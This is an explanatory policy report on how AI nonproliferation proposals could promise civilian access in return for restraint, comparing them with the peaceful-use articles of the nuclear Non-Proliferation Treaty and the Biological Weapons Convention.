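# Peaceful Uses and Benefit Sharing in AI Nonproliferation Proposals

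## What a restraint-for-access bargain is and how to recognise one

In a restraint-for-access bargain, states accept limits on a dangerous technology in return for a promise of access to its civilian uses. The best-known example is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons, and all of them agreed to share equipment and knowledge for nuclear energy. Researchers have since proposed limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States restricts exports of the specialised chips on which AI runs. The texts setting out these limits differ in whether they promise comparable access. They need to be read carefully, because similar-sounding clauses can impose very different obligations.

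If diplomats ask a government without a leading AI industry to cap the size of the AI models its companies may train and to admit inspectors to its data centres, its officials will want to know what the country gets in return. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most states worry less about governing the most advanced AI than about obtaining it. Stauffacher thinks they will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder".

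Events in 2026 gave these governments a reason to want the answer in writing. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction, but the partner countries' access had depended on its permission.

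### What AI nonproliferation tries to control

Nonproliferation means keeping a weapon, or the means of making it, from spreading to new owners, whereas disarmament concerns existing owners. Nonproliferation rules tend to need a bargain because they restrict those without the weapon more than those who have it. In the NPT, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party (a state that has formally joined) promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The security think tank BASIC describes the treaty as a bargain that connects disarmament obligations with rights to peaceful uses, so access was only part of what the non-nuclear states expected. A promise of access is mainly a reason to join a regime and stay in it (adherence). Getting members to keep the rules (compliance) usually takes other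 tools as well.

The rules are complicated because nuclear and AI technology are both dual-use, meaning the same equipment or knowledge can serve civilian or harmful purposes. An enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and an AI capability that helps medical researchers may also help someone design a toxin.

Governments manage this overlap partly through safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts civilian technology to a banned use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out for nuclear material. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish a violator itself. Its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

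Under export controls, a government requires its companies to obtain a licence before they ship listed goods abroad, and it can refuse to grant one. Exporting states often coordinate their lists in informal supplier groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. A state agrees to safeguards when it signs a treaty and can ask for something in exchange, but it has no vote on another country's export controls and may receive nothing in return for them.

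AI nonproliferation applies the same thinking to dangerous AI capabilities and to the chips and models behind them. In practice it usually means chip export controls, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, though the idea extends to models, algorithms and data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates the start of a de facto nonproliferation regime to the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

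Chips attract this attention because they supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The case for controlling compute comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A large training run often needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them from a buyer much more easily than data or an algorithm. Compute is also easy to measure, usually by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Finally, few companies make the most advanced chips. Some steps in chip production depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

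The comparison with uranium no longer holds once training is over. Training produces weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike a group with a bomb design, which still has to find fissile material, a group that obtains a model's weights has skipped the most expensive step. Sastry and colleagues point out that using the weights takes only moderate expertise.

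A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can remove a published model's protections by training it further. They also find that open weights let poorly funded developers adapt models to minority languages or to tasks such as medical note-taking. Regulators may therefore most want to contain open weights, which poorer states have good reason to ask for.

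### Five kinds of promise

Benefit sharing means giving other states a share of a technology's gains, whether as equipment, access, money, training or a say in decisions. The term covers promises of very different strength, five of which are easy to confuse. The NPT contains four of these five.

A right to use the technology protects a state's own efforts to develop it. Article IV of the NPT, for example, preserves an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state with engineers, money and uranium can act on this right, but the right does not oblige anyone to provide a reactor to a state without them.

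A duty not to hamper a state limits what others may do to it. In Article III of the NPT, for example, the parties agreed that safeguards should avoid hampering their economic or technological development. An AI equivalent might forbid inspectors to interrupt ordinary commercial computing. But suppliers and buyers can disagree about what counts as hampering. A supplier that refuses an export licence will say it is preventing misuse, and the buyer will call the refusal hampering.

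Unlike either promise, a duty to help requires someone to hand something over. Article IV also commits parties "in a position to do so" to cooperate in developing nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. But this duty sets no amount or date, so a supplier might claim to have met it by offering only a few training courses.

A promise to supply specific goods removes much of that room. The NPT came closest to this in Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers of the time hoped to use for large excavations. The article names the good, excludes research and development costs from the price, and provides for an international body through which states could obtain it, but leaves the details to a later agreement.

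Non-party exclusion is a different sort of inducement, in which members deny goods or trade to states that stay outside. This gives states a reason to join even if members offer them nothing new. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an AI version, a draft treaty under which only parties could own or operate certain AI chips. Non-parties would clearly lose out, but it is harder to say what members would gain, since permission to own chips does not guarantee that anyone will sell them.

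One article can contain more than one of these promises, as Article IV does, so classifying a text sentence by sentence is safer than relying on a heading such as "peaceful uses" or "international cooperation".

### Seven questions to ask of a text

A government that knows what kind of promise it is being offered still has to judge how much the promise is worth, and the following questions can help. They apply to operative clauses, the provisions that create duties or rights. The preamble to the NPT, for instance, affirms that the benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties, but any duty to supply them would have to be in the articles.

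1. What does the state give up? Restraint can mean renouncing a weapon, keeping training runs below a set number of FLOP, or admitting inspectors. The cost varies by country. A training cap affects a state with large data centres at once, while a state without them gives up a future option.

2. What do the other parties promise? Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between resources for developing AI (such as compute and technical training), access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. These are poor substitutes for one another. A government that wants a domestic AI industry gains little from discounted subscriptions to a foreign model.

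3. To whom do they promise it? The beneficiaries may be all parties, developing countries, or a list of partners that the supplier picks. It also matters whether companies and universities can claim the benefit or only governments.

4. Is it a duty or a permission? "Shall" and "undertakes" normally create duties, while "may" and "are encouraged to" leave the supplier free. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" can turn a duty back into something close to a permission.

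5. Who pays? If the text names no payer, the recipient may have to pay the market price or wait for a donor. Stauffacher argues that an AI bargain will only be credible if access is "real, funded, and early".

6. What conditions apply? A state can satisfy some conditions by its own conduct, for example by accepting inspections. Others depend on the supplier's foreign policy. A 2026 commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes membership of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, compute and critical minerals, as conditional on geopolitical alignment. No state can meet a condition like that once and be sure of having met it for good.

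7. What can a state do when a supplier refuses access? It might have a right to written reasons, an appeal to a neutral body, replacement supplies, or permission to suspend some of its own obligations. The NPT has no specific procedure for refused assistance. It does allow a party to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is a drastic answer to a refused export licence.

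### Trying the test on an invented clause

Here is a short clause of the kind a negotiator might receive in a first draft:

> No Party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Parties in a position to do so are encouraged to facilitate access to advanced AI for peaceful purposes, subject to their national laws.

A stronger version could keep the first sentence and replace the second. "The Agency" stands for whatever inspectorate the treaty would create.

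> No Party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In return, the Supplier Parties listed in Annex A shall provide every other Party that admits the Agency's inspectors with the yearly computing time set out in Annex B, for any civilian use. The Supplier Parties shall bear the cost in the shares listed in Annex A. A Supplier Party may refuse only after the Agency finds that the recipient has used the computing time for a banned purpose. If a Supplier Party refuses without such a finding, the other Supplier Parties shall provide the missing amount within sixty days.

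| Question | First draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| What does the state give up? | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, plus freedom from inspection if it wants the computing time |
| What do the other parties promise? | "Access to advanced AI", with no definition | A yearly amount of computing time |
| To whom? | Nobody in particular | Every party outside Annex A that admits inspectors |
| Duty or permission? | Permission | Duty |
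| Who pays? | No answer in the text | The supplier parties, in fixed shares |
| What conditions apply? | Each supplier's national laws | Inspection, and no finding of misuse |
| What can a state do when a supplier refuses? | Nothing under the clause | Claim the missing amount from the other suppliers |

The first draft's cap on training binds every party, but its sentence about access obliges no one to help, because the word "encouraged" makes helping optional. The last five words of that sentence weaken it further. A supplier could pass an export ban, which would be one of its national laws, and then refuse every request without breaching the clause. Even a willing supplier could claim that a free chatbot counts as "access to advanced AI".

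Under the rewrite, suppliers promise a specific good, and a recipient can check each year whether the computing time has arrived. The recipient also takes on a heavier obligation, because it has to let inspectors in. A fixed amount of computing time may look generous when states sign but trivial a few years later. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year, and the quantities in Annex B would need similar review. The replacement rule may also fail if the largest supplier refuses, because the others might not have enough chips to make up its share.

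Supplier states would have much less reason to object to the first draft, which places no burden on them beyond the training cap that everyone accepts. The rewrite commits them to a yearly expense and limits their freedom to refuse a country they distrust. Some may decline to sign it, and a detailed promise of computing time is of little use if Annex A is empty.

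## What the nuclear treaty promised in Article IV and what it delivered

In Article IV, the NPT's negotiators mostly chose a general promise of civilian nuclear help, which suppliers would sign more readily than a detailed one. Civilian nuclear technology has spread widely since 1968, but governments have kept arguing over what the article obliges anyone to supply.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

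Plans to share civilian nuclear technology are older than the treaty. In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. According to *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), the agency would store this "bank" of material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and other civilian uses, especially electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

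Eisenhower's proposal would have restrained the nuclear powers, because every contribution would have left them less material for bombs. He did not ask the recipients to renounce nuclear weapons. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes by NuclearPolicy101, describes the programme's original aim as reducing the threat from arsenals large enough to destroy most major American cities.

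The IAEA began work in 1957. Its statute tasks it with spreading the benefits of atomic energy, but it never became the large bank of bomb material that Eisenhower had described. Governments instead shared most civilian nuclear technology through agreements with each other. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States shared civilian facilities under the Atoms for Peace programme as an extension of its soft power. Many countries could therefore get nuclear help before anyone asked them to sign a nonproliferation treaty.

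In 1965 the UN General Assembly set out five principles for a nonproliferation treaty, including an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces how negotiators turned these principles into articles. Mohamed Shaker had served in Egypt's delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated most of the text. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and jointly decided how to answer other countries' amendments. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes the final text as largely the product of talks between those two governments.

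Some industrialized countries cared about access as much as developing countries did. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in April 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered its peaceful use of nuclear energy. He thought West Germany's future as a modern industrial state depended on it.

### What the words of Article IV require

Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reads the "inalienable right" in the first paragraph of Article IV as one that states already have as sovereigns and that the treaty neither creates nor enlarges. On this reading, the phrase mainly prevents anyone from citing the NPT as a reason to forbid a civilian reactor. Parties hold the right "without discrimination". Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality", but Canada replied that the existing words already meant that.

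The Article IV right applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear explosives. Brazil twice failed to obtain a right to develop nuclear explosives for civilian purposes such as excavation. Goodman adds that the safeguards in Article III also limit the right, so a state that runs a secret nuclear programme cannot claim protection for it, even if it has not built a bomb.

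The second paragraph deals with help from others, and its wording became stronger in stages. The August 1967 draft gave parties only a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of information. Nigeria objected that this right means little if no one else has to take part, and asked for a duty to facilitate the exchange. Italy wanted the exchange to cover equipment and materials as well. The final 1968 text partly met both requests. The American delegate then told the General Assembly that the article recognised the right to share as "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute.

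Even so, the word "possible" leaves suppliers a lot of discretion. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to do so. He added that what a supplier received in return might also matter. "Facilitate" is also weaker than "provide", since a government can facilitate trade by approving sales that its companies choose to make. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes two rival readings. Some states hold that suppliers may withhold particular materials or technologies, while others think that suppliers must cooperate actively, with no strict limits except those in Articles I and II.

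The paragraph's last sentence obliges parties "in a position to do so" to contribute to nuclear applications elsewhere. Mexico had persuaded the drafters to turn the original right to contribute into a duty, and Chile's concerns led them to mention the needs of developing areas. Nigeria wanted the duty to apply to every party. The final wording covers the nuclear powers and, as Shaker explains, other states with advanced nuclear industries. It does not list them, so each government can judge whether it is in a position to help. According to Canada, the negotiators did not intend a programme of unlimited gifts and grants.

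Article III both supports and limits this promise. Its rule against hampering development expressly covers international trade in nuclear material and equipment, but its second paragraph forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. The NPT itself therefore requires a form of export control, and a supplier that insists on safeguards is carrying out the treaty.

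### The promises that the negotiators left out

Italy had a practical reason to want more. It had little coal or oil of its own, and most of its reactors needed enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction than natural uranium does. Around 1970, by Shaker's figures, three American plants could perform about 17 million units of enrichment work a year, compared with 400,000 at Britain's plant and at most 300,000 at France's. A country that gave up any military programme and built reactors would therefore depend heavily on the United States for enrichment.

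In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers commit to transferring agreed amounts of fissile material to non-nuclear states. The plan also included a UN fund for practical applications of nuclear energy. Other delegations praised the plan, but the committee was busy drafting the treaty and never seriously examined it.

Italy tried again in February 1968, proposing a single sentence that would protect an inalienable right to acquire nuclear materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. William Foster, the American delegate, considered the addition unnecessary. He replied on 13 March that the existing duty to cooperate "would include the supply of nuclear materials" and that Article III already protected trade in them (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting*, 1968).

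Foster also answered Nigeria, which had asked for a firmer duty that the United States had not yet accepted. He explained that such an obligation "must of necessity be a general one". Nigeria had also proposed that parties report every year to the IAEA on their nuclear cooperation, but Foster rejected this because compulsory reports might burden both the parties and the agency. The refusal left a lasting gap, because annual reports would have recorded who supplied what to whom. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that states still have no agreed criteria for judging whether a party has met its duties under Article IV.

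Other amendments would have created explicit rights to fuel-cycle technology, the processes that turn uranium into fuel and treat it after use. Goodman reports that these also failed and that the negotiators deliberately left such details out. The United States made clear that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override its existing laws, intellectual property rights or export policies, and would not compel suppliers to provide anything. A firm duty to supply would have prevented suppliers from refusing a buyer they suspected of wanting a bomb.

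Governments that had asked for more received assurances outside the treaty. The preamble to the General Assembly resolution commending the final draft affirmed that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment. Foster's statement about supply is in the negotiating record. Both help show what governments expected, but neither obliges a supplier to approve a particular sale.

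The non-nuclear states tried to improve their terms soon after the treaty opened for signature. At a conference of these states in September 1968, Switzerland asked for access to the secret techniques of uranium enrichment. The delegates settled for inviting the nuclear powers to tell the IAEA regularly what they might be able to declassify. Switzerland had also suggested moving the promise to share the technological by-products of explosives research from the NPT's preamble into its articles. These by-products were probably not worth much, since the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had already described the industrial benefits as "infinitesimal".

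### What became of peaceful nuclear explosions

The NPT's most detailed promise of a benefit was in Article V, but nobody received the peaceful nuclear explosions it offered. The article was meant to make up for the treaty's ban on non-nuclear states making any nuclear explosive, even for digging canals. Peaceful explosions looked like a real prospect at the time. Foster told the committee that American authors had published more than 400 unclassified reports and articles on them.

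In preparation, the IAEA's board approved guidelines for observing peaceful nuclear explosions. But the parties never concluded the special agreement that Article V envisaged, and no state obtained an explosion through the article. The Acronym Institute reports that by the 1995 review conference, delegates had largely agreed that Article V had lapsed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but it has not entered into force.

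Article V specifically promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which was no help once governments lost interest in them and came to see any nuclear explosion as a proliferation problem. Article IV refers only to equipment, materials and information, so it could cover later uses of nuclear technology without an amendment. The drafter of a long-lived treaty may therefore want to fix the amount of help while letting the parties change its form.

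### What states received

Goodman measures delivery mainly by the IAEA's spending on assistance, which rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Much of this 62-fold rise reflects higher prices, a larger world population and a growing number of IAEA members. Goodman calculates that the increase is about 50 per cent greater than those three factors can explain. Spending that only kept pace with them would have reached roughly $105 million in 2024, so about a third of that year's total was additional help.

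The money pays for work in energy, health, agriculture and industry. The IAEA's Rays of Hope initiative expands access to radiotherapy in low- and middle-income countries, where 70 per cent of cancer deaths occur. The money also supports the use of radiation to sterilise male insects, which suppresses pests such as screwworm. These services are useful, but the programme's budget is small compared with the cost of nuclear power. If the agency divided $156 million equally among the NPT's 191 parties, each would receive less than $1 million a year.

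Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to over 30 today. Goodman attributes this spread to agreements between governments and contracts between companies, through which most nuclear cooperation takes place. The United States alone has 25 such agreements covering 49 countries, according to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

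It is harder to tell how much of this Article IV caused. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, credits the NPT with part of the growth in assistance, because donors gave extra money to projects in member states to demonstrate their commitment to the bargain. In 2010, for example, the United States and Japan helped to launch the IAEA's Peaceful Uses Initiative at an NPT review conference. But the agency was helping countries before the treaty existed. Maletta and colleagues point out that it still does not explicitly require a recipient to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, although it attaches other safety and peaceful-use conditions. The countries with nuclear power also include India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. (Whether Article IV led other states to join is a separate question, which a later section examines.)

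On this record, parties to the treaty received more civilian nuclear help after 1968 than before, and review conferences gave donors occasions to offer it. But much of the technology would probably have spread through ordinary trade anyway.

### Enrichment and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The longest dispute over Article IV concerns enrichment and reprocessing, two parts of the fuel cycle that can produce bomb material. Reprocessing plants do so by separating plutonium from used fuel. A state with either kind of plant is much closer to a bomb than one that only runs reactors on imported fuel.

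The NPT does not mention enrichment or reprocessing rights. During the negotiations, the United States told other governments that the treaty would permit enrichment under IAEA safeguards, and the Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate. Goodman concludes that the NPT generally allows a state to build enrichment and reprocessing plants but does not oblige anyone to sell them. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that, as the treaty neared UN approval, a State Department analyst warned that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw from the treaty, and then quickly acquire weapons.

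Suppliers responded with their own rules. From 1971, a group of exporters called the Zangger Committee worked out which items Article III(2) covers and published them in a "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a demand for safeguards. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 participants. They agree on guidelines by consensus, but each government issues or refuses its own licences.

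The Nuclear Suppliers Group has tightened its export conditions over time. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, participants added a list of dual-use goods and began telling one another when they refused an export licence. They also agreed to send trigger-list items only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material. Since 2011 the group's guidelines have referred to the additional protocol as a condition for supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors access to more information and places. The NPT does not require states to accept it, and Egypt and Brazil have objected to efforts to make it a condition of cooperation.

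Individual suppliers can also change their terms. Shaker writes that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required every country with an American nuclear cooperation agreement to renegotiate it to match the new law. The United States also suspended exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Shaker found that the act had sharply increased other countries' concern about supply. Western European states had already begun building their own enrichment plants, an option few poorer countries had.

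### Have export controls denied states what Article IV promised?

The Non-Aligned Movement, to which many developing states belong, argues that these controls on peaceful transfers discriminate against its members and are inconsistent with Article IV. Its members reject the distinction between "sensitive" and ordinary technology, which does not appear in the NPT. They also object to a group of exporters making the rules and would prefer that all states negotiate them. Pakistan adds that suppliers apply their own rules unevenly, citing the special treatment they gave India.

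Suppliers reply that the right to peaceful uses has conditions. The American official Christopher Ford told the 2005 review conference that claims that other states were wrongfully blocking legitimate nuclear programmes were "spurious" (Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*). Suppliers also argue that controls make trade easier, because an exporter is more willing to sell when it trusts the buyer not to divert the goods. France took an intermediate position in 2004. It held that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items, but suggested that suppliers might relax unduly strict rules on those.

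Goodman thinks there is little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed states' rights. The findings of Maletta and colleagues mostly support his view. The NSG's chair stated in a 2022 document that exporters had refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That year, EU governments refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods of every kind, worth 0.04 per cent of the EU's exports to the rest of the world. Several studies of why nuclear power programmes succeed or fail emphasise domestic politics, economics and shocks such as accidents, rather than export controls.

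This evidence is weaker than it looks. The NSG does not collect or publish figures on licences, so outsiders have to rely on a summary from its own chair. The EU figure covers far more than nuclear goods. Counts of refusals also miss buyers that never apply because they know they would be refused. For example, if no supplier will discuss selling a government an enrichment plant, the statistics will not record a refusal.

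Maletta and colleagues also cite studies in which countries with export controls trade more in advanced goods. Controls may build trust, as suppliers believe, or countries may adopt controls when they expect to trade more. The complaint seems weakest for reactors and medical uses. It seems strongest for enrichment and reprocessing, where suppliers openly restrict sales, although the wording of Article IV gives buyers the least support there.

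The complaint has nevertheless gained political support. China, itself an NSG participant, sponsored three General Assembly resolutions criticising "undue" restrictions on peaceful technology. Votes in favour rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, with 53 states opposed each time. Maletta and colleagues report that several governments and commentators believe China's main target is the American-led controls on semiconductors and other advanced technologies. If so, China is applying an old argument about nuclear trade to the dispute over AI chips.

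### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran is the hardest case for Article IV because it claims the right to enrich uranium after breaking safeguards rules. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 the agency's board found it in noncompliance. The UN Security Council later imposed sanctions that restricted Iran's nuclear work. Iran argues that the sanctions, and later attacks on its facilities, violate its right to peaceful uses, and that other states must respect its decisions about its fuel cycle.

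Goodman argues that Article IV does not settle whether Iran may enrich uranium. Safeguards create a presumption that a programme is peaceful, but a state loses that presumption when it hides activities from inspectors. Whether Iran may enrich then depends on the prohibitions and duties in Articles I, II and III. The treaty has no rule on how long a breach should affect a state's access to technology or how the state can restore that access. Diplomats have had to settle such terms case by case, as they did in a 2015 agreement with Iran that the United States left in 2018.

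The dispute dominated the end of the NPT review conference in New York in May 2026. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. An early draft of the outcome document discussed both Iran's safeguards violations and the attacks. Negotiators later replaced both discussions with one paragraph that included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

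*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US delegation insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks on safeguarded facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward for adoption, announcing that the parties had no consensus. Viet mentioned difficulties with several sections but called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

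Peaceful uses thus contributed to the breakdown mainly through a quarrel over one country's programme. The draft covered nuclear cooperation in general in a separate section. Goodman had warned before the conference that debates over rights tend to be "both bitter and pointless", because only text that repeats the treaty can win consensus. Goodman advised delegates to focus on practical assistance instead.

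### The separate promise to disarm

Some see Article VI's promise of disarmament negotiations, rather than access to technology, as the main return for giving up nuclear weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium calls this exchange the treaty's "Grand Bargain". Like Article IV, Article VI names no quantities and sets no deadline.

The results of the treaty's disarmament promise are also disputed. The consortium puts the combined American and Russian arsenals at over 60,000 weapons in the mid-1980s and about 8,000 in 2020. The nuclear powers cite this reduction as progress, while many other parties see the remaining weapons as evidence that the promise is unfulfilled. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together at the 2026 conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,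 warned them afterwards not to assume that others would keep their nonproliferation obligations regardless. A party may therefore feel cheated by the NPT even if it has received all the civilian help it wanted.

### The seven questions applied to Article IV

| Question | Answer for Article IV |
|---|---|
| What does the state give up? | Nothing under Article IV itself. Articles II and III require non-nuclear-weapon states to forgo nuclear explosives and accept safeguards. |
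| What do the other parties promise? | To respect civilian programmes, facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information, and help to develop nuclear applications |
| To whom? | All parties, with special attention to non-nuclear-weapon states and developing areas |
| Duty or permission? | A duty, but one so general that a breach is hard to prove |
| Who pays? | No answer in the text. In practice, donors fund assistance and buyers pay for commercial supplies. |
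| What conditions apply? | Conformity with Articles I and II, and safeguards on exports. Suppliers have added conditions of their own. |
| What can a state do when a supplier refuses? | Complain at a review conference, look for another supplier or withdraw from the treaty |

The last answer is the weakest. When Foster rejected Nigeria's request for a firmer duty in 1968, he said that review conferences could examine how the parties had carried out Article IV. The parties seek consensus at these conferences, so a supplier can block criticism of its own conduct. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed outcome, and the next will be in 2031.

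## What the biological treaty promised in Article X and why it is disputed

In 1971, diplomats in Geneva reused much of the 1968 NPT's language on civilian technology in a treaty on biological weapons. The *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, and nearly every state has since joined. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, and its Article X promises cooperation in peaceful uses of biology. Governments have disagreed for about four decades over how much help Article X requires, and they were still negotiating over it in December 2026.

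The BWC places the same restraint on every party, so its parties cannot easily describe civilian help as compensation for a lesser status, as non-nuclear states can under the NPT. The parties differ mainly in what they can do with biology. Some have large biotechnology industries, while others struggle to run a modern public health laboratory.

### Wording from the nuclear treaty

Poland proposed language on peaceful cooperation in 1970, in a draft treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Similar language entered the separate talks on biological weapons in 1971, when Bulgaria and other Soviet-bloc states submitted a draft that largely followed the NPT. Brazil and other nonaligned states then suggested amendments, including one that added a duty to cooperate in the "development and application" of biological discoveries, which they hoped would narrow the gap between them and richer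 countries.

These amendments seem to have met little resistance, even from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The negotiators cared more about disarmament, and the new wording did not commit any state to specific spending. It also gave states that had never considered a biological weapons programme another reason to join.

### Two duties in one article

The first paragraph of Article X says the parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop and apply biological discoveries, especially to prevent disease. Most of these phrases come straight from Article IV of the NPT and are just as vague about how much help a party must give. Unlike Article X, the NPT at least mentions the needs of developing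 areas.

Article X's second paragraph requires parties to implement the BWC without hampering their economic or technological development, or international cooperation in peaceful biology. The NPT has a similar rule for its safeguards, but the BWC has no inspectors, so states have mostly used the BWC's rule to criticise export controls and sanctions.

The difference between the two paragraphs matters when, for example, a country wants to make vaccines and needs a fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms. If a foreign government blocks the sale without a good security reason, the buyer can complain under the second paragraph. A buyer that cannot afford the fermenter has not been hampered by anyone, so it would have to rely on the first paragraph and argue that richer parties should help with money or training. A donor could reply that it already meets its duty by helping other countries.

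### The ban on transfers in Article III

A fermenter bought for peaceful work could also grow anthrax bacteria for a weapon. Article III of the BWC therefore forbids parties to transfer biological weapons, or the means of producing them, to anyone, or to help any state or group acquire such weapons. An exporter has to judge what the buyer intends, and either supplying a weapons program or refusing a peaceful buyer could conflict with the treaty.

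The parties have tried to reconcile the two articles at their review conferences, held roughly every five years. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites six conferences that noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the treaty. Three of these also called for "effective national export controls", so that governments authorise transfers only for permitted uses. Buyers can quote the first statement and exporters the second, but neither statement specifies who decides whether a use is peaceful, so in practice the exporting government does.

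### From avoiding harm to giving help

Article X caused little controversy in the treaty's early years. As the Non-Aligned Movement grew more influential, its members shifted their attention from the rule against hampering development to a claimed duty to actively support it. Starting with the second review conference in 1986, the parties listed steps that would strengthen the article, including training scientists, improving disease surveillance and expanding the capacity to make vaccines. The conferences did not settle how much each party had to do.

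In the first paragraph of Article X, parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange and "shall" cooperate. This wording is hard to reconcile with some experts' belief that the article was only meant to keep the treaty from obstructing legitimate work. In 1971, before the treaty existed, the nonaligned states had asked for a duty to cooperate. Their claim that Article X entitles them to particular equipment is weaker, since the text names none.

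Exporting countries, meanwhile, began to coordinate their controls. Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons. The group added pathogens and biological equipment to its control lists in the early 1990s. Each member still issues or refuses its own export licences, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

As with nuclear exports, many developing states objected to controls they had no vote on. They also complained of secrecy, because the group does not publish its members' reasons for refusing exports. A buyer may therefore be unable to contest a refusal or learn which security measures would satisfy the exporter. The group's defenders reply that its standards apply to everyone its members trade with, and that buyers can learn the requirements in advance.

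### The protocol talks and their collapse in 2001

In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would help them carry out the BWC and check compliance with it. Cooperation under Article X was one of the group's four main topics and among the most fiercely contested. Delegates still moved closer to agreement on the kinds of help the protocol should cover, such as training, disease surveillance, vaccines and technology transfer. They also agreed to work with bodies such as the World Health Organization.

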